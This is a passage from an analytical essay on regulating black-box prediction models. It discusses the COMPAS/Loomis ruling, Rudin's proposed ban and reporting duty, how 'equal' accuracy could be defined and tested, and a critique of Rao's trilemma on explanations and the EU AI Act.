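The ruling thus requires neither an accurate nor an intelligible explanation of the score. The warnings give a judge reasons to doubt the score but no way to decide how much weight it deserves. Rudin points out that COMPAS doesn't account for how serious the current crime is, and suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge who could read the formula would see the omission, but none of the five warnings mentions it. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, so the ruling still binds only Wisconsin's courts.

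### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin's stronger proposal would ban deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. The weaker proposal would require any organization that introduces a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

Both respond to a problem with incentives. A company can charge for each prediction from a secret model, but has no obvious way to profit from three published rules. It also may lose nothing when its model fails, for example when a typing error in a risk score adds years to a prisoner's sentence. Rudin also cites the 2018 California wildfires, when Google displayed a private company's air-quality predictions. The company's model rated the air as good while other models rated it as dangerous and people found ash on their cars.

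### Who builds the comparison model?

Rudin would put the burden of searching for an interpretable model that performs as well on the organizations that produce black boxes, but they have a reason to search badly. Although finding such a model would settle whether one exists, a failed search proves very little. A seller could compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a neural network from 2018, which Rudin objects to, and report that interpretable models fall short.

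A regulator could instead keep a hidden set of past cases and let anyone submit an interpretable model for testing on it. Entrants would still need training data, and the best data may belong to the seller or be private medical records. A less accurate model could also match the black box by luck. Suppose each test has a standard error of 1 percentage point, and 100 people submit models that are really 2 points less accurate than the black box. Each model has about a 2.3% chance of appearing at least as accurate, so if the results were independent, there would be about a 90% chance that at least one would. The regulator would therefore have to retest the winner on fresh cases before ordering anyone to withdraw a product.

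### What counts as equal?

A law can't define "equal" as "not significantly different", because the result would depend on the number of test cases. Take two models that give different yes-or-no predictions for 10% of people. In each of those cases one model is right and the other is wrong, so the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about

√(0.10 / n)

where n is the number of people in the test. With 1,000 people this is 1 percentage point, so a black box that is really 1 point better would usually pass as equal. With 100,000 people it is 0.1 points, and a lead of only 0.3 points would usually be significant. A seller could save its product just by running a bigger test.

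The law would need to set a margin, as the researchers in the MASAI breast-screening trial did before they compared the two procedures. It would also have to assign the burden of proof, which decides the outcome when a test is inconclusive. Suppose the margin is 1 point, and a test puts the black box's lead at 1 point with a confidence interval from −1 to 3. The test doesn't show whether the lead is above or below the margin. The seller would have to withdraw the black box if it bears the burden of proof, as Rudin suggests, but could keep selling it if the regulator bears the burden.

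The margin also has to depend on how much harm errors could cause, because a small gap in how well two models rank patients can mean dozens of missed diagnoses per 10,000 patients. Two models with the same average accuracy can still differ in accuracy for a particular group. The law would also have to define "interpretable". Rudin argues that no single definition fits every field and wants to keep the term broad. But a broad definition could let a company comply with an additive model of 57 curves, or with a prototype network whose similarity scores nobody can follow.

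### Trade secrets and incentives

A ban on black boxes would have to cover secret models as well as complex ones. Otherwise a company could replace a neural network with a simple points-based score and refuse to publish it. COMPAS, which may be simple enough to understand, could also stay secret.

Rudin suggests replacing developers' lost profits by paying them a lump sum for a model and then releasing it to the public. Universities and charities might also build models for public purposes. This is most practical where a government is the customer, since a court system can pay for a published formula or refuse to buy a secret one, even without a general ban. Companies face a greater risk in private markets, where a competitor who could run a company's black box might train a readable model to copy it. The copy would need to be as accurate as the original but would not have to match every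 prediction. It could then replace the company's product, even though the company's own research had made the copy possible. Rudin accepts that a ban applied too broadly could discourage companies from work that would benefit society.

Companies also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming a model. Rudin replies that a well-designed score should improve only when the thing it measures improves, so that raising a credit score would mean becoming a better borrower. This is true of paying off a debt, but a model might use an indirect sign of reliability, such as the brand of an applicant's phone, which the applicant can change without becoming more likely to repay. Such a model could lose accuracy once published, so the regulator would have to consider how each model would perform after disclosure as well as how it performed on old records.

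### When no equal exists

If no interpretable model matches the black box, the ban allows the black box and imposes no further conditions. The ban would therefore have the least effect on image models, which are the hardest to replace with interpretable ones. Other rules, such as required trials or independent audits, would have to cover those cases.

Rudin's ban also rules out a black box only when an interpretable model is at least as accurate. Suppose the interpretable model is half a percentage point less accurate, which means 50 more mistakes in 10,000 loan decisions. If applicants who could read the model got more than 50 mistakes corrected, it would lead to fewer wrong decisions overall. The ban would still permit the black box, unless the comparison covered the whole process, including appeals.

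The reporting duty avoids some of these difficulties because the law wouldn't have to define "equal". A hospital could see that a black box is half a point more accurate and decide whether that is worth the loss of readability. It would also be easy to add the duty to existing law, as one more figure in the instructions that Article 13 of the AI Act will require. Rudin expects the risk of public criticism to make companies build their comparison models carefully. That works only if outsiders can repeat the comparison, so the duty needs independent testing as much as the ban does.

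A published comparison may also change nothing. Rudin acknowledges that evidence of simple models matching COMPAS had not slowed the justice system's move towards proprietary tools. The reporting duty is a reasonable first step for buyers who want good models, such as a hospital that can choose another product after reading the report. The case for the ban is stronger where the people affected, such as defendants, can't choose which tool is used.

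### How much of Rao's trilemma is a theorem?

Rao argues that no regulatory framework can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. Rao assumes that people can follow explanations only up to some level of complexity. By Rao's complexity gap theorem, if a model is more complex than that, any explanation that is simple enough to follow and gives an output for every input must be wrong for at least one input.

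That much is mathematically proven, but it doesn't show that the error is more than negligible. Rao states that the error becomes non-negligible as the model's complexity goes further beyond the human limit. However, the result Rao cites for this gives the same minimum error however far the model exceeds the limit, and that minimum can be a single wrong answer among all possible inputs.

A more complex model does not necessarily predict better. If a short rule list predicts as well as a neural network, people can have the best available predictions and an exact, readable explanation of them. Rudin's ban covers these cases.

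Rao suggests that Article 13 of the AI Act may contain a contradiction, because it requires interpretable output from systems that must also be accurate. But the accuracy requirement concerns how well the system performs its task, not how closely an explanation copies the system. The duties to individuals require the principal reasons, the main elements of a decision, or the procedure applied to one person's data, rather than a second model that covers every input. A short statement of that kind can be exactly true of a very complex model, so the theorem doesn't make these laws impossible to obey.

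Rao advises regulators to limit the length and error of explanations, with different limits for different purposes. This advice is more useful than the impossibility claim. For example, a rule could require a one-page summary of a lending model to match at least 95% of its decisions in every listed group of 1,000 or more applicants. A lender could show by testing that its summary complies. But if the lender found no such summary, the regulator couldn't tell whether none exists or the lender hadn't looked hard enough, because no general method can find the shortest adequate explanation.

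Rao also recommends stricter error limits for riskier uses, and presents this as a theorem about optimal regulation. The proof assumes that higher risk calls for lower error, which is a value judgement. But for a given model, lowering the error limit can lengthen the shortest adequate explanation and never shortens it, so the people with the most at stake could receive the explanations that are hardest to read. Rao accepts that for the riskiest uses, regulators may have to limit the complexity of the model itself. The alternatives are to tolerate more error or to give up explanations that people can follow, and the mathematics doesn't determine which of the three a regulator should choose.
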